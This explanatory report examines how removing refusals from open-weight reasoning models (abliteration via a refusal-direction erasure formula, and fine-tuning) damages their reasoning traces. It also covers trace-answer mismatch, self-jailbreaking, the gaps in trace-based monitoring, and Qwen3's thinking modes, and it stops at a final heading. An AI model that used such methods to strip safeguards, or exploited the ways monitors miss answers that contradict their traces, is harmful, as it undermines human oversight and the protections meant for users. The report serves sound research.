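# How removing refusals from reasoning models damages their reasoning traces

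## Reasoning traces and the two ways of removing refusals

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. Several developers release theirs as open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, run it and change it. These models are usually trained to decline some requests, and hobbyists and researchers publish *uncensored* versions that decline fewer. Making these versions sometimes damages the chain of thought.

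An uncensored model can fail to finish reasoning about a question that gives it no reason to refuse, such as how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two bolts of blue and half as much white. The model keeps reasoning until it reaches the token budget (the maximum length of output that the test allows, where a token is a word or a piece of one) and never gives an answer. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares twelve uncensored versions of a Google reasoning model. The worst version failed this way on 504 of the 1,319 word problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school arithmetic, while Google's original model did so on 100.

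### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text before it. An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the user's prompt. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace (or trace) between a pair of special tags, then uses the same process to write the answer. The answer starts only after the model writes the closing tag, and the model computes it from everything in the trace as well as the prompt.

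Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied the text between the tags. They used another language model to label 400 traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and checked the labels themselves. The traces follow a regular order. In the robe problem, one of their examples, the model restates the question (problem definition), then calculates that half of two is one and that two plus one is three (the "bloom" cycle). It then checks its reading of the question three times, considering whether "that much" refers to the blue fibre, whether it could mean half of something else, and whether it could mean half of the total. Each of these reconstruction cycles gives three again. The trace ends with a line expressing confidence.

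The opening and closing stages are about the same length whatever the task. Only the reconstruction cycles get longer, so one would expect a loop to form there.

Whether a reasoning model refuses depends a good deal on its reasoning trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi gave four reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five traces for each prompt and five answers for each trace, and a grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one trace led to five zeros and another to five ones, the pooled scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the standard deviation within each trace would be 0. Fixing the trace removed much of the spread in all four models, though the size of the effect varied. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average remaining spread was 0.003,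 so the trace almost entirely determined whether the model refused.

### Three origins of reasoning ability

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got long traces by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The experimental one, R1-Zero, earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the tags. The content of the reasoning earned nothing. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training weighted each attempt by how its reward r compared with the rest of the group:

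A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If the reward counts only correctness and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training then makes each right attempt more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.58. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also got longer and used the word "wait" more often, though there was no reward for either.

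R1 itself, the model for general use, went through more stages, including one that covered safety. In that stage, DeepSeek scored the whole response, including the trace, with a grading model it had trained on 106,000 labelled prompts.

Distillation, which takes less compute, trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on roughly 800,000 samples from R1, without any reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that this worked better than its attempts to run reinforcement learning directly on small models. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was likewise distilled from a 235-billion-parameter model, without the reinforcement learning that the larger model went through. They also point out that DeepSeek documents no safety training for the models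 it distilled from R1, which presumably learned to refuse from R1's examples.

Reasoning learned through distillation may be shallow. On prompts where the trace decides whether the model complies, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome in the Llama-based R1 student. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually. The researchers suggest that distilled traces may have the form of deliberation without all of its function. That seems plausible, but the two models also differ in size, so the contrast can't be attributed to distillation alone.

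gpt-oss-20b had a third kind of training, in which a model learns to reason over a written safety policy. OpenAI's name for it is deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to recall the policy in its trace and apply it to the request; then reinforcement learning, with a judge model supplying the reward, strengthens the habit. The three origins overlap, since gpt-oss-20b owes its general problem-solving to reinforcement learning as well. But in a model like this, much of the case for refusing is written out in the trace, so an edit aimed at refusal acts on the same text that carries the reasoning.

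### Abliteration

Abliteration removes refusals by editing a model's weights, without retraining. It is based on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied 13 open chat models that wrote no reasoning traces. The researchers ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged its activations (the lists of numbers a model computes internally at every token) over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the refusal direction, r. When they erased the part of the activations along r, the models mostly stopped refusing. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for a list of the benefits of yoga, which a model declined because yoga could be dangerous.

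If r has length one, the erasure is

x' = x − r(r·x)

where x is an activation and r·x measures how far x extends along r. A corresponding change to the weights makes the erasure permanent.

A toy case shows the catch. Suppose an activation has only two numbers: the first tracks how unsure the model is about its last step, the second how dangerous the request looks. (Real activations have thousands of numbers and no such labels.) Ideally r would be (0, 1). But suppose dangerous requests also tend to raise uncertainty, so that the averaging yields r = (0.6, 0.8). Now the model is halfway through a sum, quite unsure, with no danger in sight: x = (5, 0). Then r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and

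x' = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The uncertainty signal has lost more than a third of its strength and the danger signal is no longer zero, even though the problem had nothing to do with refusing. An activation lying entirely along r, such as (3, 4), becomes (0, 0), whatever it represented.

How much this matters depends on what else lies along r in a real model, which nobody knows in advance. Arditi and colleagues note that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name. In their chat models, the side effects looked small. For the largest model in each of five families, GSM8K scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 percentage points. But all five lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers think this drop makes sense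 because the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

Later results are less reassuring. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares the market bets that edited and original models placed on the same evidence. The edited models bet on the upside 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often. Their confidence fell in one family, Gemma, and rose in the other, Qwen, so the side effects seem to depend on the model. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that reasoning models lose more ability under this kind of edit than chat models do.

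### Fine-tuning, and a measure of drift

The other route is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, in this case ones where it answers requests it used to refuse. This is the older method. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmful examples undid safety training, and other work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened it by accident. Fine-tuning needs example answers as well as requests, and the damage depends heavily on what those examples contain. The two routes can also be combined. Two of the twelve models in the Abliterlitics comparison are small trained add-ons whose maker used an abliterated model to build the teacher.

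For either route, people like to have one number for how far the changed model has drifted from the original. The usual choice is KL divergence. If the original gives each possible next token t the probability P(t), and the changed model gives it Q(t), then

KL = Σ P(t) × ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

which is zero when the two agree exactly. Go back to the robe problem, just after the trace has reached three, and pretend that only three continuations exist.

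| Next token | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| closing tag | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "Wait" | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| "So" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sum is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.25 × ln 1, or about 0.17. Even a small shift like this can have a large effect over a long trace. If the same choice comes up after every check, the chance that the original model is still going after ten checks is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. For the changed model, it is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about one in eighteen.

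A low published KL figure is weak evidence that a model's traces are intact, because these figures usually cover only the first token of a response. Abliterlitics measured first-token KL over 100 harmless prompts and got values from 0.05 to 2.28. The highest value came from the model that left 504 problems unfinished, but lower values didn't match the number of unfinished problems well. A model at 0.24 left 259 unfinished, while one at 0.28 left 91, fewer than the original model. Testers also report different figures for the same model. The model card for *gemma 4 12B it abliterix* gives 0.0735, while Abliterlitics measured 0.0895.

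### Who makes uncensored models, and why

Many of the makers are individuals or small groups who publish on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some are tired of over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, a problem measured by the OR-Bench benchmark. Some object to political censorship, especially in models from Chinese companies. Some write fiction containing material that cautious models refuse to write. Others work on safety and want a model that will answer their test questions. The *abliterix* card, for example, gives its purpose as "safety research, red-teaming, and evaluation" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points), though stating a purpose doesn't limit who downloads the file.

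Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method could remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They argued that this did not change the risks of open weights by much, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals, but they expected this to matter more as models became more capable and began to act on their own. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek warned that better reasoning makes a dangerous plan more workable and that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections.

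### Faults in models nobody has edited

Reasoning traces also go wrong in models whose refusals haven't been removed. When DeepSeek released one such model, R1-Zero, it warned of "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*). In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the language mixing to a base model that had learned from several languages, mainly English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the intended language, although this slightly lowered performance.

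That helped, but R1 still has milder forms of the faults. It may reason in English about a question asked in a language other than English or Chinese, and DeepSeek warns in its model card that the released R1 models can repeat themselves endlessly. Marjanović and colleagues call R1's habit of going back over settled points *rumination*, and found more word-for-word repetition on harder problems. One of their examples asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. R1 reached the correct answer, 720, in its first pass. It then tried a different approach, got 240, and went back and forth between the two answers. By the twentieth cycle it had arrived at 480.

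So an uncensored model that repeats itself on an arithmetic problem, or switches to Chinese partway through, may only be doing what the original model did. The damage is the difference between the two models on the same problems with the same token budget. For the Gemma model described at the start, that difference is 404 unfinished problems, out of the 504 that the uncensored version left unfinished.

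## Traces that argue for refusal before the answer complies

Some uncensored models write a trace that finishes normally and concludes that the model should refuse, then comply anyway. An edit aimed at refusal could cause this trace-answer mismatch by disconnecting the answer from the reasoning while leaving both readable. The mismatch alone doesn't prove damage, though, because original models sometimes show it too, and several more ordinary patterns are easy to confuse with it.

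### Mismatch and its lookalikes

Take an invented example, in which a user asks for a forged doctor's note to excuse a day off work.

| Pattern | Where the trace ends up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-answer mismatch | This is forgery, so decline | The note |
| Wavering, then compliance | This is forgery, but it might be a prop for a play, so write it | The note |
| Risk noted, cautious answer | The user could lose their job over this, so add a warning | The note, with a warning |
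| Restored refusal | This is forgery, so decline | A refusal, from a model edited to stop refusing |

The answer contradicts the trace's conclusion only in a mismatch. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They collected DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful requests in jailbreak templates (text designed to get round refusals) and had OpenAI's o3 look for risky patterns. They instructed o3 to distinguish "reasoning-answer inconsistency" from two kinds of vacillation. In strong vacillation, the model considers in its trace whether to grant the harmful request itself. In weak vacillation, it rejects that request but considers keeping the persona or format that came with it. Their inconsistency category is slightly wider than trace-answer mismatch because it includes the reverse case, where the model treats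 a request as fine in its trace but refuses without explanation in its answer.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on R1 responses that had passed a safety filter. Removing the inconsistent responses and every other remaining risky pattern except weak vacillation from the training data did not make the model safer. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the success rate of attacks from 45% to 21%.

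Safety training doesn't rule out a mismatch between the trace and the answer either. The researchers created one set of training data under an instruction to begin the answer with "Sorry" whenever the reasoning called for refusal. They show a failure by a model trained on this set during an automated attack that repeatedly rewords its request. In the trace, the model concludes that it should decline outright, and its answer opens with an apology. The answer then starts again with "Sure" and gives harmful instructions.

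Wavering is much better documented than mismatch. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave original reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts, and divided each trace into risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model recognised the harm early on but later overrode that judgement, which they call self-jailbreak. The share was 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

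They then sorted the self-jailbreaks from five models by how the override happened. In all five, the model most often decided that a warning would make the answer acceptable (57% to 59% of cases). In another 37% to 41%, it gave the request an innocent reading, such as curiosity or study. The few remaining cases involved faulty logic about contradictory instructions in the prompt. These are shares of self-jailbreaks, not of all responses, so they don't show how often a model complies. But a tester who counted every trace that mentions danger before a compliant answer would count most unsafe answers from an ordinary reasoning model, even though the model had typically decided to answer by the end of the trace.

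A restored refusal is different because it can only happen after a change to the model. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that activations carry part of a reasoning model's refusal and the trace carries another part, so an unaltered trace can restore a refusal that a change to the activations had weakened. The study covered only R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the smaller Llama-based model distilled from R1, and did not test whether the arguments in its traces drove its answers. The same effect may explain why some uncensored builds of Qwen3.8 refuse only when they write a trace. When those builds refuse, the edit has failed, but the trace and the answer agree.

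### How often original models do it

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measured how often trace and answer disagreed in five unedited models. One judge model looked for a sentence in the trace where the model being tested both recognised the harm and responded by refusing, stopping or steering towards something safer. Another judge rated the safety of the whole trace and, separately, of the answer. A trace counted as safe if it passed either check. On 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, trace and answer disagreed in 26.2% of responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 23.6% from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and none from gpt-oss-20b. On 500 prompts from SafeChain, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 22.4%.

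Those rates cover disagreement in both directions, and most of it probably isn't trace-answer mismatch. Three people checked 100 responses from the 14-billion-parameter model by hand. The automatic judges had labelled 13 of these as an unsafe trace with a safe answer and 5 as a safe trace with an unsafe answer. The human majority agreed with 4 of those 5 labels. Even 4 may be too high, since one sentence in favour of refusing is enough to make a trace "safe", and later reasoning in the trace may reverse it.

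One would expect a few mismatches between trace and answer per hundred harmful prompts from a weakly safeguarded model, even before anyone edits it. The measurement shows only that the two disagree, although the paper's term for this, "deceptive safety alignment", suggests intent.

### Where reasoning models settle on refusal

A mismatch between trace and answer is surprising only if the trace normally determines the answer. The experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, described earlier, gives the most direct evidence that it does, at least partly. Compliance scores varied less among answers that shared a trace than among all the answers to a prompt (up to 25, five from each of five traces). Their average standard deviation was 0.108 versus 0.212 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 0.003 versus 0.045 in gpt-oss-20b.

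Some of that fall would occur even if the traces had no effect on the answers. Suppose that only one of 25 answers complies, with a score of 1, and the rest score 0. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Within traces, it is 0.4 for the trace that led to the complying answer and 0 for the other four, so the average is 0.08, less than half as much. gpt-oss-20b refused most of the prompts, so its scores had little spread to begin with.

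The prompts that split cleanly by trace are more convincing. For these, the pooled spread was at least 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5, while the spread within traces was 0.03 or less. Some traces led to refusal nearly every time and others to compliance nearly every time, which would almost never happen by chance.

To find where the outcome settled, the researchers took 32 such prompts for each of two models. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish the response ten times from each cut. This showed the contrast described earlier: the opening sentence often settled the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the outcome formed gradually in gpt-oss-20b. Opening sentences from the Llama-based student had broadly similar effects on a Qwen-based student of the same teacher, although one opening averaged a compliance score of 0.18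 in the Llama-based student and 0.58 in the Qwen-based one. The effects were most likely similar because both students picked up the same associations from R1, but nobody tested the sentences on R1 itself.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, placed the decision even earlier. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any visible reasoning. Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the classifier told them apart 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first token's text was almost useless for this. They also cut traces short and collected eight responses from each shortened trace. By a fifth of the way through, the responses varied very little. All four models scored under 0.2 on a scale where coin flips would score 0.875.

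gpt-oss-20b was one of those four models, so this seems to clash with the gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw. The choice of prompts probably explains it. They had picked the rare prompts on which a model's traces disagree, while Ri and colleagues pooled thousands of harmful and harmless ones, and most requests aren't close calls. A good forecast at the first token also isn't the same thing as a finished decision, because the same prompt can still lead to a refusing trace on one run and a compliant trace on the next.

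This evidence about mismatch has a gap, because the grader that scored compliance for Yamaguchi and colleagues was given the prompt and the answer but not the trace. If a trace concluded that the model should refuse and all five answers complied, the spread within that trace would be zero. The experiment would then count the trace as fully determining the outcome, even though all five answers contradicted it.

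The paper prints one before-and-after example of removing refusals from gpt-oss-20b. The original trace identifies the kind of request, cites the policy against it and concludes that the model must refuse. The altered trace starts with a note about being careful and staying legal. It then includes speculation about who the user might be, an innocent reading of the request, and a remark that one phrase doesn't fit that reading, but it continues anyway. The answer that follows complies in full and scores 1, where the original scored 0.

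By the definitions above this is wavering, because the trace never concludes that the model should refuse. The intervention applies to every token the model writes, including those in the trace, so one would expect the reasoning to shift along with the answer. A single printed example can't show how often that happens, but it does mean that mismatch isn't the obvious result of removing a refusal direction, since something else would have to keep the trace from shifting.

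### Why an edited model might still recognise harm

One possible explanation is that models represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examined the internal states of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last word of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed text from the chat template. Harmful requests clustered together at the end of the instruction even when the model went on to answer them, but at the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

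That is only a correlation, so the researchers added a test in which refusing and judging something harmful call for opposite words. They appended a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if not. When they pushed the model's activations along the harmfulness direction, its reply changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they pushed along the refusal direction, which ordinarily makes a model refuse harmless requests, the reply generally stayed "No", which suggests that increasing refusal generally didn't change the model's judgement of harm.

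They also found that the harm signal barely changed in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. In Qwen2, a detector built on that signal caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught 17.8%. However, *HARC* (2026), which describes a training method that ties the two directions together, reports jailbreaks that suppress both.

If reasoning models work the same way, an edit could remove most of the tendency to refuse but leave the recognition of harm in place, so the trace could still mention the danger. That would explain the wavering and the warnings quite well. It would explain mismatch less well, because a trace that ends in "so I must decline" has gone beyond recognising harm to refusing, which the edit was supposed to suppress. Zhao and colleagues studied chat models without traces, and the models with refusals removed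 were fine-tuned, so extending their findings to abliterated reasoning models is a guess.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that would produce a real mismatch between trace and answer, even in a model that hasn't been edited to remove refusals. The researchers trained a probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse, based on its internal state at each point in the trace. In several poorly safeguarded reasoning models, the estimate climbed, stayed high through most of the trace, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Better safeguarded models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small share of the models' attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When they made a model stop thinking early, the drop was smaller and the model refused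 more often.

The stretch of high probe scores may not represent an intention to refuse. The probe learned "refusal" from responses to harmful requests and "no refusal" from ordinary chat, so it may also have learned to detect harmful subject matter. In that case the model would be recognising harm throughout the trace and settling on an action only at the end, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues saw across the end of a prompt.

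Zhou and colleagues also found that, in a two-dimensional projection, the distance between R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts grew from 18.6 at the start of the trace to 49.6 at the start of the answer. They attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards safety only in the answer. That explanation fits this model badly, because DeepSeek trained it without reinforcement learning and scored both the trace and the answer when training its teacher model for safety. A simpler explanation is that the model can draw on the whole trace as well as the prompt when it starts its answer.

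### DuoNeural's claim about model size

DuoNeural, which publishes abliterated models on Hugging Face, makes the most specific claim about mismatch in edited models. Its *Qwen3-8B Abliterated* (2026) and *Qwen3-14B Abliterated* (2026) report "CoT dissociation", in which the trace "retains safety reasoning while the output complies". It appeared in 1 of 3 probes (harmful test requests) for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, 2 of 5 for the 8-billion one and 4 of 5 for the 14-billion one. DuoNeural concludes that dissociation grows with model size.

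| Edited model | Dissociation | 95% interval | Compliance before edit | Compliance after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 of 3 | 6–79% | 3 of 3 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 of 5 | 12–77% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 of 5 | 38–96% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Thirteen probes are too few to establish a trend with model size. The intervals for the smallest and largest models overlap across most of their length. Together, those two models had five dissociations in eight probes. If size made no difference, the larger model would still account for at least four of the five about 29% of the time. The smallest model also faced fewer probes, so part of the apparent rise could come from differences in which requests each model was given.

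The two model cards also seem inconsistent. According to the later one, models of all three sizes refused a probe about manipulation, but according to the earlier one, the 4-billion-parameter model complied with every probe before its edit. Perhaps that model wasn't given the manipulation probe in the earlier tests, or perhaps its behaviour changed.

A bigger problem is that the edits may not have caused the dissociation. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models complied with four of five probes both before and after the edits. DuoNeural also reports KL divergences of about 0.00000016 and 0.00000015, which would mean that the edits barely changed the models. The smallest value in the comparison of uncensored Gemma models described earlier was 0.05, more than 300,000 times as large. Neither card gives a dissociation count for the original Qwen3 models, so readers can't tell whether the edits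 changed the rate.

This doesn't prove that the edits did nothing. Like most published KL figures, DuoNeural's cover only the first token of output. In thinking mode, where Qwen3 writes a trace before answering, that token is nearly always the opening tag, even if the reasoning after it has changed. Compliance counts can also hide a change. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a quiz question about swallowing gum. Suppose a model's margin for the true answer over the best false one falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after an edit. The model still answers correctly, so its score is the same, but two thirds of the margin is gone. A compliance count of four out of five both before and after an edit could hide a similar weakening.

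Another DuoNeural model, however, is evidence against the edit as the cause of this mismatch. According to the model card for *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning Abliterated*, the original model's traces contained active safety reasoning, but it complied anyway. The edit slightly altered the reasoning and left compliance unchanged.

Some of the dissociations were also probably not mismatches. The one trace that DuoNeural quotes, from the 8-billion-parameter model, describes the requested thing as a security risk that may be illegal without permission. It then includes a plan to make sure the user understands the risks, and the answer complies with caveats. This is the warn-and-answer pattern that Mao and colleagues found to be the most common self-jailbreak in original models. In Qwen3, it made up 57.9% of self-jailbreaks at 8 billion parameters, 58.2% at 14 billion and 59.0% at 32 billion. These figures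 come from far more prompts than DuoNeural's and barely change with model size. They measure the mix of self-jailbreaks, so they can't rule out a rise in true mismatch with size, but they provide no evidence of one.

### What a fair test would need

The original and edited models should get the same prompts under the same conditions, with several responses to each prompt, because the trace's conclusion can vary between responses. One judge should read only the trace and decide what it concludes. Another should read only the answer and decide whether it complies. Zhou and colleagues come close to this, since they judge the trace and the answer separately and have people check a sample. Their rule for classifying traces would need to be tightened so that it depends on the trace's final conclusion, not on a single cautious sentence before it. Responses that reach the token budget before any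 answer appears should be counted separately.

The answer judge has to assess the whole answer rather than search for stock phrases. Yang and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on 50 responses and found that a phrase list caught only 36% of a reasoning model's refusals, while a safety model caught 84%. A phrase list can also mistake compliance for refusal, as with the answer that began with "Sorry" and carried on with "Sure".

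The choice of denominator matters more than it might seem. Imagine 100 responses from each model:

| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that conclude the model should refuse | 90 | 10 |
| ...followed by a compliant answer | 9 | 9 |
| Mismatches per 100 responses | 9% | 9% |
| Mismatches per refusing trace | 10% | 90% |

The share of all responses in which the trace argues for refusal and the answer complies is the same in the original and edited models. But when a trace concludes in favour of refusal, the original model nearly always refuses and the edited model hardly ever does. A test should report both the overall rate of mismatches and the rate among traces that favour refusal. The overall rate can also rise simply because a model starts complying, since a model that refuses everything has no compliant answers that could contradict its traces.

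Sample size is another problem, because DuoNeural had only five probes, or three. If about 5% of an original model's responses are mismatches, as in the sample that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, a tester needs roughly 430 independent responses from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Several responses to the same prompt aren't fully independent, so a test that samples prompts repeatedly would need more.

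### What a trace is worth as evidence

People who monitor AI systems would like to predict what a model will do from its trace, and there is a decent case that this works for original models. The hand-checked sample of 100 traces from Zhou and colleagues allows a rough estimate. The judges rated 68 traces safe, and 5 of those (about 7%) came before an unsafe answer. They rated the other 32 unsafe, and 13 of those (about 41%) came before a safe answer. A safe trace was therefore a fairly good sign that the answer would be safe, but an unsafe trace did not reliably predict an unsafe answer. The 7% may be too low, because 76% of the model's answers were safe in this sample, compared with 61% on the full benchmark. Experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues also support using original models' traces to predict their behavior.

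A trace can predict an outcome without explaining it. Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three other models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Wherever a trace switched from one leaning to the other, they cut it just before and just after the switch and collected 100 answers from each cut. In about 74% of the switches, at least 95 of the 100 answers already had the same outcome, so most of the apparent weighing up made no difference. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, cites a related result from outside safety, in which models' traces mentioned a hint less than 20% of the time when the models had used it to reach an answer.

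*Mind the GAP* also proposes a measure for agents, which act by calling software tools. It counts cases where the trace explicitly mentions risk but the agent still makes a forbidden tool call. Because the measure relies on set word patterns, it would not distinguish traces where the agent decides against the action from traces where it weighs the risk and accepts it. It has the advantage of checking the trace against something the agent did.

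None of these rates comes from an edited model, and there is no good reason to assume they apply to one. A monitor that flags traces containing a plan to comply would catch the edited gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning shifted toward compliance along with its answers. It would miss every true mismatch, where the trace contains a refusal but the answer complies.

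## Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes

DuoNeural's claim about model size is based on edited versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2025. Each model can use the same weights to write a trace before answering (thinking mode) or to answer straight away (non-thinking mode). An edit can therefore affect behaviour in both modes, and a tester who checks only one may miss changes in the other.

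### How the switch works

Switching between Qwen3's modes changes the model's input text but not its weights. A chat template wraps every conversation in fixed text, and Qwen3's template has a setting for thinking. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that turning this setting off makes the template insert an empty pair of thinking tags. Because the reasoning trace is already closed, the model writes the answer next.

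| Mode | Text in place when the model starts writing | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | start of the model's turn | opening tag, trace, closing tag, answer |
| Non-thinking | start of the model's turn, opening tag, closing tag | answer |

Users can also type `/think` or `/no_think` anywhere in the conversation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model on conversations containing several of these switches, where it had to follow the latest one. A typed switch is a weaker control than the template setting because it relies on the model to write the empty thinking block, which the template setting inserts automatically.

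Qwen3 can also answer from a partial trace if a program stops the trace at a set length and inserts a sentence about limited time, followed by the closing tag. The Qwen team did not train this ability directly and says it emerged from teaching the model both modes.

### How Qwen trained both modes

The two largest models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages of training after pre-training. The first stage was fine-tuning on long worked solutions. The Qwen team removed solutions with a lot of repetition, inappropriate language mixing, or a final summary that didn't match the reasoning. All three faults appear in uncensored models, so this filter may partly explain why the original models' reasoning is tidier. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.

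The third stage, thinking mode fusion, added the non-thinking mode by fine-tuning on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. The model from the previous stage generated the thinking examples, so that the extra training wouldn't weaken its reasoning. The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, translation, role-play and more, each with an empty thinking block before the answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on more than 20 tasks rewarded the model for following the mode switch and using the tags properly, among other things. The five abilities listed for this stage don't include refusing harmful requests, so it is unclear how much each mode contributed to what Qwen3 learned about refusal.

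Qwen distilled the six smaller models from larger ones instead of putting them through the four stages. It first trained them on a larger model's responses in both modes. Each student then wrote its own responses in one mode or the other, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the 32- or 235-billion-parameter teacher by minimising KL divergence, the usual measure of drift in uncensored models. The smaller models therefore learned to switch modes by imitation. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) says they "inherit" both modes. Distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of the four stages.

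### Separate models, then hybrids again

Qwen gave up the hybrid design after three months. Willison (2025) dates the new 235-billion-parameter Instruct model to 21 July and its Thinking counterpart to 25 July, with a 30-billion pair following on 29 and 30 July. Qwen also released a 4-billion pair. The Instruct models support only non-thinking mode, and the Thinking models only thinking mode. Fla reported in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 debuts with improved training and abilities* that Qwen would train the two kinds separately from then on to improve quality.

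That lasted about seven months. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, put both modes back into one model.

| Release | Modes | How users choose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, April 2025 | both, thinking by default | template setting or typed switch |
| Qwen3-2507, July 2025 | one per model | download Instruct or Thinking |
| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | both, default varies by size | template setting |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | both, thinking by default | template setting, plus three levels of effort |
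| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, August 2026 | thinking only | effort levels only |

Qwen no longer officially supports the typed switch in Qwen3.5. Qwen3.6 added an option to preserve earlier reasoning during a conversation. Users can't turn thinking off in the largest open Qwen3.8 model, but they can in the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max.

An "uncensored Qwen3" could therefore be a hybrid, a model that never writes a reasoning trace, or a model that always writes one. The Thinking-2507 template supplies the opening tag, so the model's output contains only the closing tag. A program that searches for a matching pair could report a missing trace even when the model is working normally.

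### Edits that may fit only one mode

The refusal direction, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, may differ between the two modes when a maker measures it at the end of the prompt. In non-thinking mode the model is about to answer, so the difference probably has a lot to do with whether to refuse. In thinking mode the model is about to start reasoning, and the answer may be thousands of tokens away. Even if the direction were the same in both modes, the model could still reason its way back to refusing in the trace, as described in the previous section.

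There is little published evidence on how removing refusals affects Qwen3's two modes differently. In *Qwen3-8B-abliterated*, mlabonne says the reasoning mode "interfered with non-reasoning refusals" and made the work harder, but gives no results by mode. However, the maker of one edited Qwen3.8-27B found the refusal direction with thinking off and reports that the edit also removed refusals with thinking on. So an edit can carry over from one mode to the other, but whether a particular edit does needs to be tested.

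### Is the original's switch reliable?

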